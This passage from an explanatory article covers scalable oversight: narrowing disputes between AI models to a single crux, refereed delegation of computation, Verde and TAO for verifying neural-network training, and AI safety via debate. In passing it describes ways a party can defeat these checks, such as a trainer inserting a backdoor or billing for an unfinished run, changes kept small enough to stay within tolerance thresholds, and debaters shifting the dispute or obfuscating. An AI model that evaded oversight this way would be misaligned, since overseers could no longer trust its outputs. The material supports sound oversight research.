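# Narrowing a costly disagreement between AI models to one checkable point

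## What does it mean to narrow a disagreement to one checkable point?

Narrowing a disagreement means replacing a hard question that two parties answer differently with a small question whose answer settles the hard one. In AI research, the parties are usually two language models or two runs of one model. An overseer has to decide which output to trust, but often knows less about the subject than the models do and has little time. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can no longer check in full.

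Checking all of an AI's work takes a lot of time and expertise. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that submits a complete social-science project. The project rests on many separate choices, and one bad choice can ruin it, such as computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the whole project directly. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematics experts graded 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, with 1,860 steps in all. Even in this tidier field, the work took over 500 hours, including several rounds of review. That is at least two and a half hours per solution and about 16 minutes per step. Reading only the final answers would have been quicker, but models can reach a correct final answer through wrong steps.

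Running a second model takes little effort by comparison. If the two models give different answers to a question that has only one right answer, the overseer learns that at least one is wrong, and the point where their work diverges is an obvious place to look for the error. Four techniques build on this: step-by-step comparison of two computations; recursive debate, where each round examines one piece of the previous round's claim; a search through written reasoning for the first step at which two solutions differ; and argument mapping, which lays out claims and the reasons for them when the reasoning isn't linear.

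### An invented example

A hospital group has 2.5 million euros to spend on scanning machines. It asks two models for a cost estimate in 12 steps. All the figures here are made up.

| Step | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
| 1: number of machines | 40 | 40 |
| 2–6: price, fittings, discount, freight, insurance | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 7: conversion to euros | at 0.90: €1,800,000 | at 1.10: €2,200,000 |
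| 8–12: duty, installation, training, servicing, reserve | plus 25% | plus 25% |
| Total | €2,250,000 | €2,750,000 |

Estimate A fits the budget and estimate B does not. Suppose an expert needs about 20 minutes to check a typical step (ring a supplier, read a tariff schedule), and so about four hours to check a whole estimate. Comparing the two estimates takes five minutes. They agree up to step 6, but at step 7 they use different exchange rates, and anyone can look up the correct rate in a minute. The central bank gives 0.90, as in estimate A, so estimate B is wrong. If everything else in estimate A is right, the hospital group can afford the machines.

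The exchange rate is a crux in this dispute, meaning a disputed point that, if settled, would change at least one side's conclusion. The term comes from human argument. The *double crux* entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in because one believes it has crocodiles and the other doesn't. Either would switch sides if they learned they were wrong about the crocodiles, so whether the lake has crocodiles is a double crux, a crux for both people.

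In research on AI models, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as any disputed premise, inference step or sub-question that emerges from the mismatch between two arguments. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a different answer to the sub-question could have changed the conclusion. This requirement matters to an overseer because two arguments can differ in many places that don't affect the conclusion. The second paper looks for cruxes across many rollouts (complete answers, with their reasoning, sampled from a model).

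Many arguments are not chains. For example, Li and colleagues take the claim that a certain statistical assumption is justified, and suppose that a reader would believe it if most of the published papers in the field were correct and supported it. Each paper then gives a sub-claim, "this paper is correct and supports the assumption". The aggregation rule determines whether the claim is true, given which sub-claims are true. Here most sub-claims must hold, whereas in the cost estimate all of them must, since one bad step makes the total wrong. A sub-claim may split into smaller sub-claims. A leaf is a sub-claim that somebody checks directly instead of splitting further.

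The judge is the person, model or tool that decides the narrowed question. The judge is usually weaker than the disputing models or has less time. In their formal model, Jiang and colleagues require the judge to be less capable than at least the stronger of the two disputing models. In the hospital's case, a clerk with a web browser could decide the question.

### Four conditions, and how each can fail

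Narrowing succeeds when four things hold together:

1. Someone can locate the point of difference.
2. Settling that point decides the answer.
3. Checking it is cheap.
4. Both sides accept, before the check, what will follow from each possible result.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

Narrowing a disagreement can fail because nobody can find the point to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example. A debater claims that some enormous number has no factors, splits the range of candidate factors into intervals, and claims that each interval contains none. If the number does have a factor, at least one of these smaller claims is false, and anyone who knew the factor could prove that with a single division. But neither debater can feasibly work out which interval contains a factor.

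If the hospital's budget were raised to 3 million euros, the estimates would still first differ at step 7, and the rate would still take a minute to look up. But both totals would fit the budget, so looking up the rate would not affect the purchase. A search for the first difference can therefore find one that doesn't matter to the decision. In *Where Reasoning Diverges*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares the written reasoning of several copies of a model and stages a short debate at the first conflict. The component that finds the conflict does not estimate whether it affects the answer. They tested the system on questions that need several linked facts, where one wrong fact usually ruins the answer, so this omission probably mattered little. It would matter more in a long report full of harmless differences.

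A single point of disagreement can still take a lot of work to check. Suppose the two estimates use the same exchange rate and first differ at step 11, on how often the machines will break down in their eighth year. The overseer can see the point of disagreement at once, it determines whether the purchase fits the budget, and both sides would accept a measured failure rate. But nobody has measured that rate, and an expert would need weeks to produce a decent substitute.

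The loser may refuse to accept the result and move the dispute to another point. Suppose the central bank gives 0.90, and model B answers that the hospital should have used the rate expected on the delivery date, which it puts at 1.10. People often do this too. Pablo, who created the entry on cruxes at the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, notes that an objection is often not the critic's "true rejection", meaning that the critic would still reject the view if the objection were fully answered. An overseer can write acceptance into the rules for models, which is hard to do with people. In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, all parties agree on the aggregation rule at the start, and a debater loses immediately if its answers to the sub-claims don't yield its own main claim under that rule. This makes the result binding, but it doesn't make the rule a good one,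 and the debate will settle the wrong question if the rule specifies today's rate when the hospital should have used the delivery-date rate.

### When narrowing pays

Write $C_{\text{full}}$ for the cost of a full check, $C_{\text{loc}}$ for the cost of locating the point of difference, $c$ for the cost of checking one leaf, and $k$ for the number of leaves that the judge has to check. Narrowing pays when

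$$C_{\text{loc}} + k\,c < C_{\text{full}}.$$

In the hospital's case, the left side is 5 + 1 × 1 = 6 minutes and the right side is about 240. If each leaf took 20 minutes to check, eleven leaf checks would still keep the left side lower, at 225 minutes, but twelve would raise it to 245. When each claim in an argument splits into $q$ sub-claims at each of $d$ levels, a full check covers $q^d$ leaves, so splitting each claim into ten over three levels gives 1,000 leaves.

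The number $k$ depends heavily on the aggregation rule. Li and colleagues consider a debater who claims that 50 out of 99 papers support an assumption. One bad paper among the 50 would overturn the majority, and it could be any of them, so an opponent has to check all 50. If the debater instead claims that two thirds of the papers support the assumption, the majority can be false only if many of the sub-claims are false, and a small random sample will probably include one.

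*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts only what the judge reads, because human time is typically among the most expensive resources. In one of its protocols, a debater writes out every intermediate value of a computation, the opponent points to a single value that does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of $s$ logic gates, the judge reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, which is 23 bits for about a million gates. The debater still has to write out all million values. Narrowing can therefore save expert time and still be inefficient in total computation, so an overseer should decide which of the two to measure before calculating whether it is worthwhile.

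Finding the point to check can be most of the work. Reber and colleagues looked for cruxes by contrasting every pair among nine forecasts of the same basketball game. The 36 pairs produced so many overlapping cruxes that a language model would have needed about 13,000 judgements per game to identify the duplicates. They made the method practical by using a lighter scoring model for this step, which required an estimated 86 times less computing.

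The work needed to check a leaf, $c$, is also hard to pin down. The 16 minutes per step in Pandit and colleagues' project is an average over people who read whole solutions. A grader who opens a proof at step 7 must first understand the definitions and results of steps 1 to 6, and $c$ should include that reading. Checking the exchange rate requires almost no such background.

Narrowing can also fail. If it succeeds with probability $p$, and the overseer falls back on a full check after a failure, the expected cost is $C_{\text{loc}} + k\,c + (1-p)\,C_{\text{full}}$. That is below $C_{\text{full}}$ whenever $C_{\text{loc}} + k\,c < p\,C_{\text{full}}$. With the hospital's numbers, narrowing only has to work slightly more than one time in forty. This calculation assumes that the overseer notices the failure, which is a large assumption. An overseer who doesn't notice will skip the full check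 and accept a wrong answer.

### Diverging steps and erroneous steps

Step 7 in the cost estimates is the first diverging step, meaning the earliest step where two lines of work disagree. This differs from the first erroneous step, which is the earliest false or unjustified step in a single line of work. Pandit and colleagues test for the first erroneous step by giving a model one solution and asking for the number of the first step with a mistake, or −1 if there is none.

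The first step where two lines of work diverge can be found by comparing them, without knowing whether either is correct, whereas finding the first erroneous step in a single line of work requires correctly judging every step up to the mistake. Even then, it is easy to pick a step that is too late, because a mistake may only become visible in a later step, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out.

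The point where two lines of work diverge is also the first mistake when one line is right throughout and the other follows it until it goes wrong. Otherwise the two can differ. Two models may take different valid routes, for instance when one converts to euros before adding the freight and the other after, so their work diverges without any error. Both may also be wrong at the point of divergence, as they would have been if the bank had given a rate of 1.00. Jiang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that at least one of the two starting answers is correct, but an overseer in practice has no guarantee of that.

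### Errors that both models share

The most serious case is an error that comes before the two estimates diverge. Suppose the hospital's tender asked for 48 machines and both models read 40, so both estimates are wrong from step 1. The overseer correctly settles the exchange-rate dispute in favor of estimate A and approves the purchase, but estimate A's total for 48 machines would be 2.7 million euros, which is more than the hospital group can afford.

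Refining the comparison can't fix this, because comparison reveals only where models differ. How much it matters depends on how often models make the same mistake, and the evidence suggests they often do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates similar to the hospital's. Across 105 pairs of small models, the two models' average errors on the same items correlated at 0.827, or at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that extreme items distort less. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of that correlation, as the paper acknowledges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same tendency in a multiple-choice test of 15 models, where the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a big enough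 panel would nearly always have included a dissenter with the correct answer. But an overseer would have many more disputes to settle with 15 models than with two.

Comparing two runs of the same model is a weak check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on graduate-level science questions, with 50 samples per question. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Newer models would give a different figure, but samples from any model can agree because of a shared habit.

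Choosing the second model from another company may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge other models' outputs, the errors of judges from different providers are about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, report a slightly more hopeful result from 38 models and ten benchmarks. They scored how often two models gave the same wrong answer, with 0 as chance and 1 as the maximum. Pairs whose answers to open-ended questions differed most in meaning scored about the same as the most similar pairs (0.139 against 0.141). But when they ranked pairs by how little pattern the raw texts share under data compression, the score fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. Choosing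 models by the compression measure might therefore roughly halve the score, but this result is a correlation, and nobody has shown that choosing models this way makes a narrowing procedure safer.

Some working systems have this blind spot by design. The system of Gao and colleagues stops without debate when the answers agree. A prompt in *Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026) tells the model to mark any step that appears in all solutions as "probably correct", needing only brief verification. This is a sensible way to spend limited effort, but it would also let through a shared error like "40 machines". Discussion can also create shared errors, when a model that began with the right answer gives it up and both models settle on a wrong one.

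The remedy is to also check steps that nobody disputes. In *CoEvo* (2026), a training method for causal reasoning, an automatic checker screens every step of every solution, whether or not the solutions disagree, and a separate procedure handles the disputed steps. This is practical because each extra automatic check takes little effort. The hospital's overseer has no such tool. At best, the overseer could pick one of the six agreed steps at random and spend 20 minutes checking it, with a one-in-six chance of catching the missing machines.

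## How can a referee find the first step at which two computations differ?

The hospital's two estimates had 12 steps each, so an overseer could compare them side by side. A computer program can run for billions of steps, and nobody could read two records of that length. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how to settle a dispute over such a program without reading the records. In the paper, a client with a weak computer hires several servers to run the same program and doesn't know which to trust. The method, called refereed delegation of computation, gives the client the right result as long as at least one server is honest. "Honest" means only that the server ran the program exactly as specified, so a server with a faulty memory chip counts as dishonest. A referee, who can run one step of the program but not the whole, judges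 the dispute.

The method relies on the program being deterministic, which means that each state of the machine leads to exactly one next state. A state is everything in the machine's memory at one moment. Both servers start from the same state because the client supplied the program and the input. If they finish in different states, there must be a step that they start in the same state and end in different ones. At least one of them ran that step wrongly, and the referee can find out which by running it.

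A majority vote among the servers would be simpler, but it gives the wrong result whenever most of them are compromised. Refereed delegation has to work even if every server gives a different answer, as van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2014) point out in *VerSum*.

### Binary search over a million steps

Suppose a program runs for 1,000,000 steps, and servers A and B report different final states. The referee asks both for their state after step 500,000. If the two states match, the servers diverge somewhere in the second half. Otherwise, they diverge somewhere in the first half. The referee then asks about the middle of that half, and keeps halving the range until one step is left. In this example, that is step 613,482, where B goes wrong.

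| Round | Referee asks for the state after step | Do A and B agree? | Steps left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | yes | 500,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | no | 250,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | no | 125,000 |
| 4 | 562,500 | yes | 62,500 |
| 5 | 593,750 | yes | 31,250 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 18 | 613,482 | no | 3 |
| 19 | 613,480 | yes | 2 |
| 20 | 613,481 | yes | 1 |

After 20 rounds, the referee knows that the servers agree after step 613,481 and disagree after step 613,482. The referee then runs step 613,482 from the agreed state and checks which server's result matches. Since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$, 20 rounds are enough for a million steps, wherever the servers first differ. Doubling the length of the program adds one round, so a billion steps need 30.

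This search finds a step where agreement turns into disagreement, but not necessarily the first one. Two runs can diverge, return to matching states (for instance, when both multiply the differing number by zero) and diverge again later. The referee can base its verdict on any such step, because one server must have run it wrongly.

The referee can also use fewer rounds by asking for more states in each. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2019) describes TrueBit, a system in which one party lists its states at $c$ points and the other names the first that differs from its own. This takes $\log t / \log c$ rounds for $t$ steps, so a million steps take six rounds with ten points per round and three with a hundred. This matters when each round is slow, as on a blockchain, where every message must wait for the network to record it.

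### Why the parties commit to hashes

The state of a large program can fill many gigabytes, so sending it 20 times would be slow. The servers send a hash of each state instead. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the data. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash. The journal version of the paper, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), shows that any family of collision-resistant hash functions is enough for the protocol.

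Hashes also bind each server to its earlier answers. Without them, B could agree with A about the state after step 613,481, then give the referee an altered version of that state, chosen so that running the next step correctly produces B's false result. The referee would run the step, get B's result, and rule against A. With hashes, the referee first checks that the state it receives matches the hash both servers agreed on. Recording the hashes also stops B from changing an earlier answer as the search narrows to the faulty step.

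A referee may be too weak to load the full state even once. The usual solution is a Merkle tree, which cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a block belongs to the data, a server sends the block and the neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root, about 20 hashes for a million blocks. One step of a program reads and writes only a few places in memory, so the referee needs only a few blocks. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, calculate that the referee's total effort grows with the logarithm of the number of steps plus the logarithm of the memory size.

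Servers can also build such a tree over the whole run, with one leaf for each state, so that the root depends on every state. In *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022), which uses this design for blockchain records, the verifier starts at the two roots, asks for the hashes just below, and always descends into the first pair that differs. This search does find the earliest disagreement, because matching hashes rule out any difference beneath them.

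### What the verdict guarantees

If at least one party ran the program correctly, the referee accepts the correct result, even if all the others are wrong and work together. This holds as long as the honest party answers every question in time and nobody finds two different states with the same hash.

The guarantee is this strong because an honest party can always work out the correct state at any step the referee asks about, by rerunning the program from the start if necessary, so it never has to guess. A cheat's record begins in the correct state and ends in a wrong one, so it must contain a false step. The debaters in the earlier example about the factors of an enormous number had no such way to work out the correct answer. Researchers have proposed debates between AI models over the middle state of a computation, but most questions people ask models do not come with a program to rerun.

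If no party is honest, the referee accepts a wrong result. Suppose that B goes wrong at step 613,482 and A goes wrong at step 800,000. The search leads to step 613,482, where A is right, so the referee rejects B and accepts A's final state, which is wrong. The referee has run only one of A's million steps and so misses A's error. The referee also never examines a mistake that A and B share.

Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, try to use payments instead of assuming an honest party. If two parties report the same result, each gets a modest fee. If they differ, the referee runs the search and pays a winner far more, and a loser nothing. Two parties who plan to submit the same made-up answer would each gain by secretly computing the right one. Kong and colleagues show that honest computation is, in a sense they define, the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair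 of strategies where neither party gains by changing strategy alone. The argument fails if the parties can make binding promises, for example to share the winner's reward.

The verdict also covers only whether the program was run correctly. If two servers run the same language model on the same medical question, the referee can establish what that model outputs, but not whether the advice is sound. If the servers run different models, both can run correctly and still give different answers, so their disagreement does not reveal a faulty step.

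### Verde: disputes over training a neural network

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype, Quin, for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. Neural networks are harder to handle because one state includes billions of numbers and one training step is a huge computation. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to neural networks in *Verde*. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that runs machine learning on other people's computers. In their setting, a client pays several providers, called trainers, to train the same network on the same data. A trainer might stop early and bill for the full run, or deliberately insert a backdoor.

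Verde's first phase finds the training step at which two trainers diverge, and its second phase finds the single operation within that step where they diverge.

In the first phase, the trainers save and hash only a fixed number of checkpoints, spread evenly over the run, because hashing the network after every step would take too long. Arun and colleagues measured about 15 seconds to hash an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the data its training algorithm carries from step to step, on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. At that rate, hashing after each of a million steps would take 174 days. In a dispute, the referee compares the two trainers' lists of hashes and finds the first checkpoint at which they differ. Both trainers re-run only the interval ending at that checkpoint, saving more closely spaced checkpoints, and the process repeats until the interval is one step long. Because the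 lists are short, sending a whole list at once is quicker than searching it by repeated halving.

With $N$ checkpoints at each level, the trainers repeat a fraction

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots$$

of the original training. Arun and colleagues put this at under 6% for 20 checkpoints and under 1.1% for 100. In a run of a million steps with 100 checkpoints, for example, the trainers would repeat 10,000 steps and then 100 of those again. The price of more checkpoints is storage. For the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter model, 20 checkpoints take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take a few terabytes.

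At the end of this phase, the referee could settle the matter by running the disputed training step. But that would require a machine large enough to train the network, which the referee doesn't have. The second phase breaks the step into operators, the basic operations of a neural network, such as one matrix multiplication. The trainers list the operators in a fixed order, and for each they record what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first record that differs and looks at how it differs:

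- If the trainers disagree about which operator belongs there or how it connects to the others, the referee consults the client's description of the network.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source. An input from the last agreed checkpoint must come with a Merkle proof, which only the honest trainer can supply. An input from an earlier operator must match that operator's output, which both trainers have already accepted.
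- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee runs the operator.

The referee doesn't have to do any of the network's arithmetic unless an output is disputed, and even then the work takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Large operators can be split again, and the largest one in most language models splits into pieces that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

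A trainer might try to give one account of its computation in the first phase and a different one in the second. Verde prevents this by making each checkpoint's hash the root of a Merkle tree over all the operator records of the step that produced the checkpoint. The records a trainer shows in the second phase must therefore produce the hash it gave in the first.

### When two honest parties get different numbers

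This assumes that two correct runs give identical results. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that this is usually true for the simple virtual machines used on blockchains, but that machine learning complicates it. Most neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary from one GPU model to another.

The order matters because computers round after each addition. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Let $a = 65504$, $b = -65504$ and $c = 1$. Then

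$$(a+b)+c = 0+1 = 1, \qquad a+(b+c) = 65504-65504 = 0.$$

In the second sum, $b+c$ should be −65503. But at this size FP16 can represent only every 32nd whole number, so the result rounds back to −65504 and the 1 disappears. The same thing happens on real hardware. Badash and colleagues multiplied two short lists of numbers for which the exact answer is 0.002, and got 0 on an Nvidia L40S GPU and 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100.

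In a dispute between two honest trainers with different GPUs, the search would lead to an operator like this one. The referee would run it on a third machine and rule against the trainer whose hardware was less similar to that machine. The referee also can't ignore small differences, because they can grow over a long training run until the final networks behave differently.

Arun and colleagues solve the problem by fixing the order. Their library, RepOps, provides versions of common operators that add numbers in the same sequence on every GPU. It still works in parallel where the order makes no difference, for instance by computing different cells of a matrix at the same time. The library slows the work down by the following amounts, compared with standard software:

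| Model | GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Two trainers who each take 67% longer use about 3.3 times the computing of a single ordinary run, or about 9.5 times in the worst case in the table. Arun and colleagues estimate that proving the same computation cryptographically takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running it. For a network with 125 million parameters, proving one pass through the model takes over a minute, and proving one training step takes about 15 minutes. The advantage of a proof is that it needs no honest party, so the client can hire a single untrusted provider and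 check the proof.

The 2025 version of RepOps also handles only one GPU per trainer, while developers train large models on many. It supports only 32-bit numbers, although most developers use shorter formats to save time and memory. Arun and colleagues describe a 2024 alternative by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in which the trainer calculates in higher precision, rounds the results, and records the rounding decisions that could go either way. This slowed the training of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4, but it produced 18 megabytes of rounding records per step, or 18 terabytes over a million steps.

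*Hawkeye* leaves the provider's computation unchanged and has the checker simulate the provider's hardware. Nvidia doesn't publish exactly how its chips add and round, so Badash and colleagues worked it out with specially chosen inputs. For example, to find out which numbers a chip adds first, they mixed tiny numbers with huge ones that cancel out, and checked which tiny ones were still in the sum. They then wrote a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor, and it reproduced multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices bit for bit in every test across three generations of Nvidia chips. The provider loses no speed, but the checker has to know which GPU the provider used. The simulator covers only matrix multiplication, so a full check needs other tools for the remaining operators.

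Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, tolerate small differences instead of removing them. They ran each model on four types of Nvidia GPU with 50 inputs, recorded how much each operator's results varied, and set thresholds at three times the largest variations. In a dispute, one party divides the network's operators into consecutive groups, and the challenger picks the first group whose output differs from its own by more than the threshold. The two parties repeat this within the chosen group until one operator remains. With two groups per round, this took 11 to 13 rounds on the four models tested, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once. Without a dispute, the system added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, an open language model.

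A cheat could exploit a tolerance by making changes small enough to fall within it. Yao and colleagues tested this by searching for small changes to the intermediate results that would alter a model's final answer while staying within the thresholds. None of these attacks succeeded, even when the team tripled the measured thresholds. The system also raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. But the team measured the thresholds on only four types of GPU, so an honest party's results on different hardware might exceed them.

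The weak point is the last step, checking the final operator. A referee can do this with little computation by using a theoretical limit on rounding error, but for language models this limit is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured thresholds. Up to 2.4% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B passed this check. When the check is inconclusive, a committee re-runs the operator and votes. The result is then reliable only if most of the committee is honest, which is a much stronger assumption than one honest party. An overseer who wants the original guarantee has to accept slower operators or know the hardware well enough to imitate it.

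### Disputes among many parties

With more than two parties, the referee can run the search on pairs of them. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum suggested either successive rounds, each of which eliminates one dishonest party, or simultaneous matches between every pair that disagrees. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) explain in *Dave* why both fail if anyone can join. An attacker can register thousands of false identities, each with its own wrong result. The successive rounds then go on almost indefinitely, and the simultaneous matches overwhelm the honest party.

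In a knockout tournament, players with false results would eliminate each other, so a player with the correct result would have to win only about 20 matches even with a million rivals. But an attacker can defeat a simple tournament by entering the correct result and then deliberately giving false answers during the search. The referee would then eliminate the correct result along with the player who entered it.

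Nehab and Teixeira's 2022 design prevents this by requiring each party to commit at the start to a hash of its entire run, using a tree with one leaf per state. The referee rejects any later answer that doesn't fit the tree. A party that has committed to the correct history therefore can't misrepresent it later, and any other honest party can defend that history, no matter who submitted it.

*Dave* speeds up this tournament. Its referee is a program on the Ethereum blockchain, where an attacker may be able to block other people's messages for up to a week in total. A party might therefore miss a deadline because its messages were blocked, so the 2022 tournament allowed for this delay in every round. *Dave* uses rounds much shorter than a week, and the referee removes a claim only after it has lost more rounds than blocked messages could explain. Nehab and colleagues calculate that a dispute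 ends within two to five weeks for any realistic number of false claims, and that the honest side's costs grow only with the logarithm of the attacker's losses. According to figures they cite, an honest party would need at least 13.4% of the attacker's spending to win under BoLD, a rival system, and 51% under Optimism's.

A knockout tournament reduces the number of matches for any overseer, although week-long delays are specific to blockchains. If 15 parties run the same program and report 15 different results, comparing every pair takes 105 matches. A knockout takes 14, and the party with the correct result plays in at most four of them.

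### Choosing between two models with one experiment

Refereed delegation checks a computation that the parties agree on. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) applies the idea to deciding which of two models makes better predictions. Its example is a researcher with two models that predict how proteins interact. To check one prediction, the researcher has to make the proteins, purify them and image them with an electron microscope. Comparing the models on random samples might take thousands of such experiments, on the order of $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ if the researcher will accept a model whose error rate is up to one percentage point higher than the other's.

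The simplest version of their method uses two provers, parties with the knowledge or resources to find the true answers, and assumes that at least one of them is honest. The researcher sends both provers the sampled proteins and asks each for the true result and both models' predictions for every protein. If the provers agree on everything, the researcher accepts their values. If they disagree, the researcher checks one disputed value directly and from then on uses only the values from the prover who was right. One experiment is enough because an honest prover never reports a false value, so a single false value shows that the prover who reported it is dishonest and the other is honest. The other experiments are still necessary, but the provers can do them.

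Random samples are less useful when both models are very accurate. If their predictions differ for only one protein in a billion, a random sample will almost certainly contain no such protein. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman therefore have the provers help the researcher sample from only the inputs on which the models differ. The provers must support the sample with evidence that the researcher can check. When each prediction is either right or wrong and all inputs are equally likely, the chosen model's error rate is, with high probability, at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the better model, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the researcher chooses. The sample size grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the researcher still makes only one query to the ground truth.

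For other measures of error and other input distributions, the guarantee weakens to a factor of $3+\varepsilon$, so the researcher could end up with a model that has about three times the error of the alternative.

If the provers know nothing about the models in advance, the number of predictions they need grows exponentially with the length of the input, and Canetti, Linder and Wagaman prove that no general method can avoid this. An honest trainer in Verde, by contrast, repeats only a few percent of its earlier work. The assumption of an honest prover is also harder to satisfy here than in refereed delegation, because the prover has to report every true value correctly, not just follow the program. Two language models acting as provers would probably each get some values wrong, so the model that fails the single check could still be the more accurate one.

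## How does debate narrow a claim that cannot be replayed as a computation?

Refereed delegation works only when there is a program to rerun. If two models disagree about whether a contract protects the buyer, there is no program and no list of states to compare. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that the models argue instead and a person decide which of them won.

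Each debater sees the question and states an answer. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss. Developers would use these verdicts to train a model that debates against copies of itself. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues think should be tested in each setting.

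"AI safety via debate" gives the example of deciding where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them gives up because no reply could change the judge's mind. The judge hears about the passport, but not about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has admitted that Bali is better than Alaska.

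The possible points, objections and replies form a tree that is usually far too large for a person to read, so a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, where an amateur can't tell whether an expert's opening move was good but can watch two experts finish the game and count the score. The score is evidence about the opening move only if both players are strong. Likewise, a debate is good evidence about the whole tree only if each debater would have found the other's worst mistake.

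### What an ideal debate could settle

To find out how much a debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast program and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. "Fast" means polynomial time: the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. With one debater to propose solutions, it can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. With two debaters, Alice wins on question $q$ if

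$$\exists x\,\forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1,$$

where $H$ is the judge's verdict. In words, she needs a statement $x$ that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies ($y$). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

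Counting prime numbers is another example. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to 26, so at least one count is false. Bob points to a false count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 |
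| 75–99 | 5 | 4 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 |
| 88–93 | 2 | 1 |
| 91–93 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to do some addition and check whether 91 is prime. It isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91.

For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the debate would take about 1,000 rounds, which a computer acting as judge could handle easily. But Bob has to know which counts are false, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need around $2^{500}$ steps, too many for any real debater. Irving and colleagues call the PSPACE result an analogy and don't expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE, but it gives them hope that a weak judge needn't limit what the debaters can do.

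Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which two agents competed to convince a simple image classifier by revealing a few pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Debaters must not be able to fake what they reveal. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

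### A dispute over a code change

Recursive debate makes the narrowing explicit, because each round is about only one sub-claim from the previous round. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with a coder model that writes a large change to a program and a reviewer model that looks for flaws in it.

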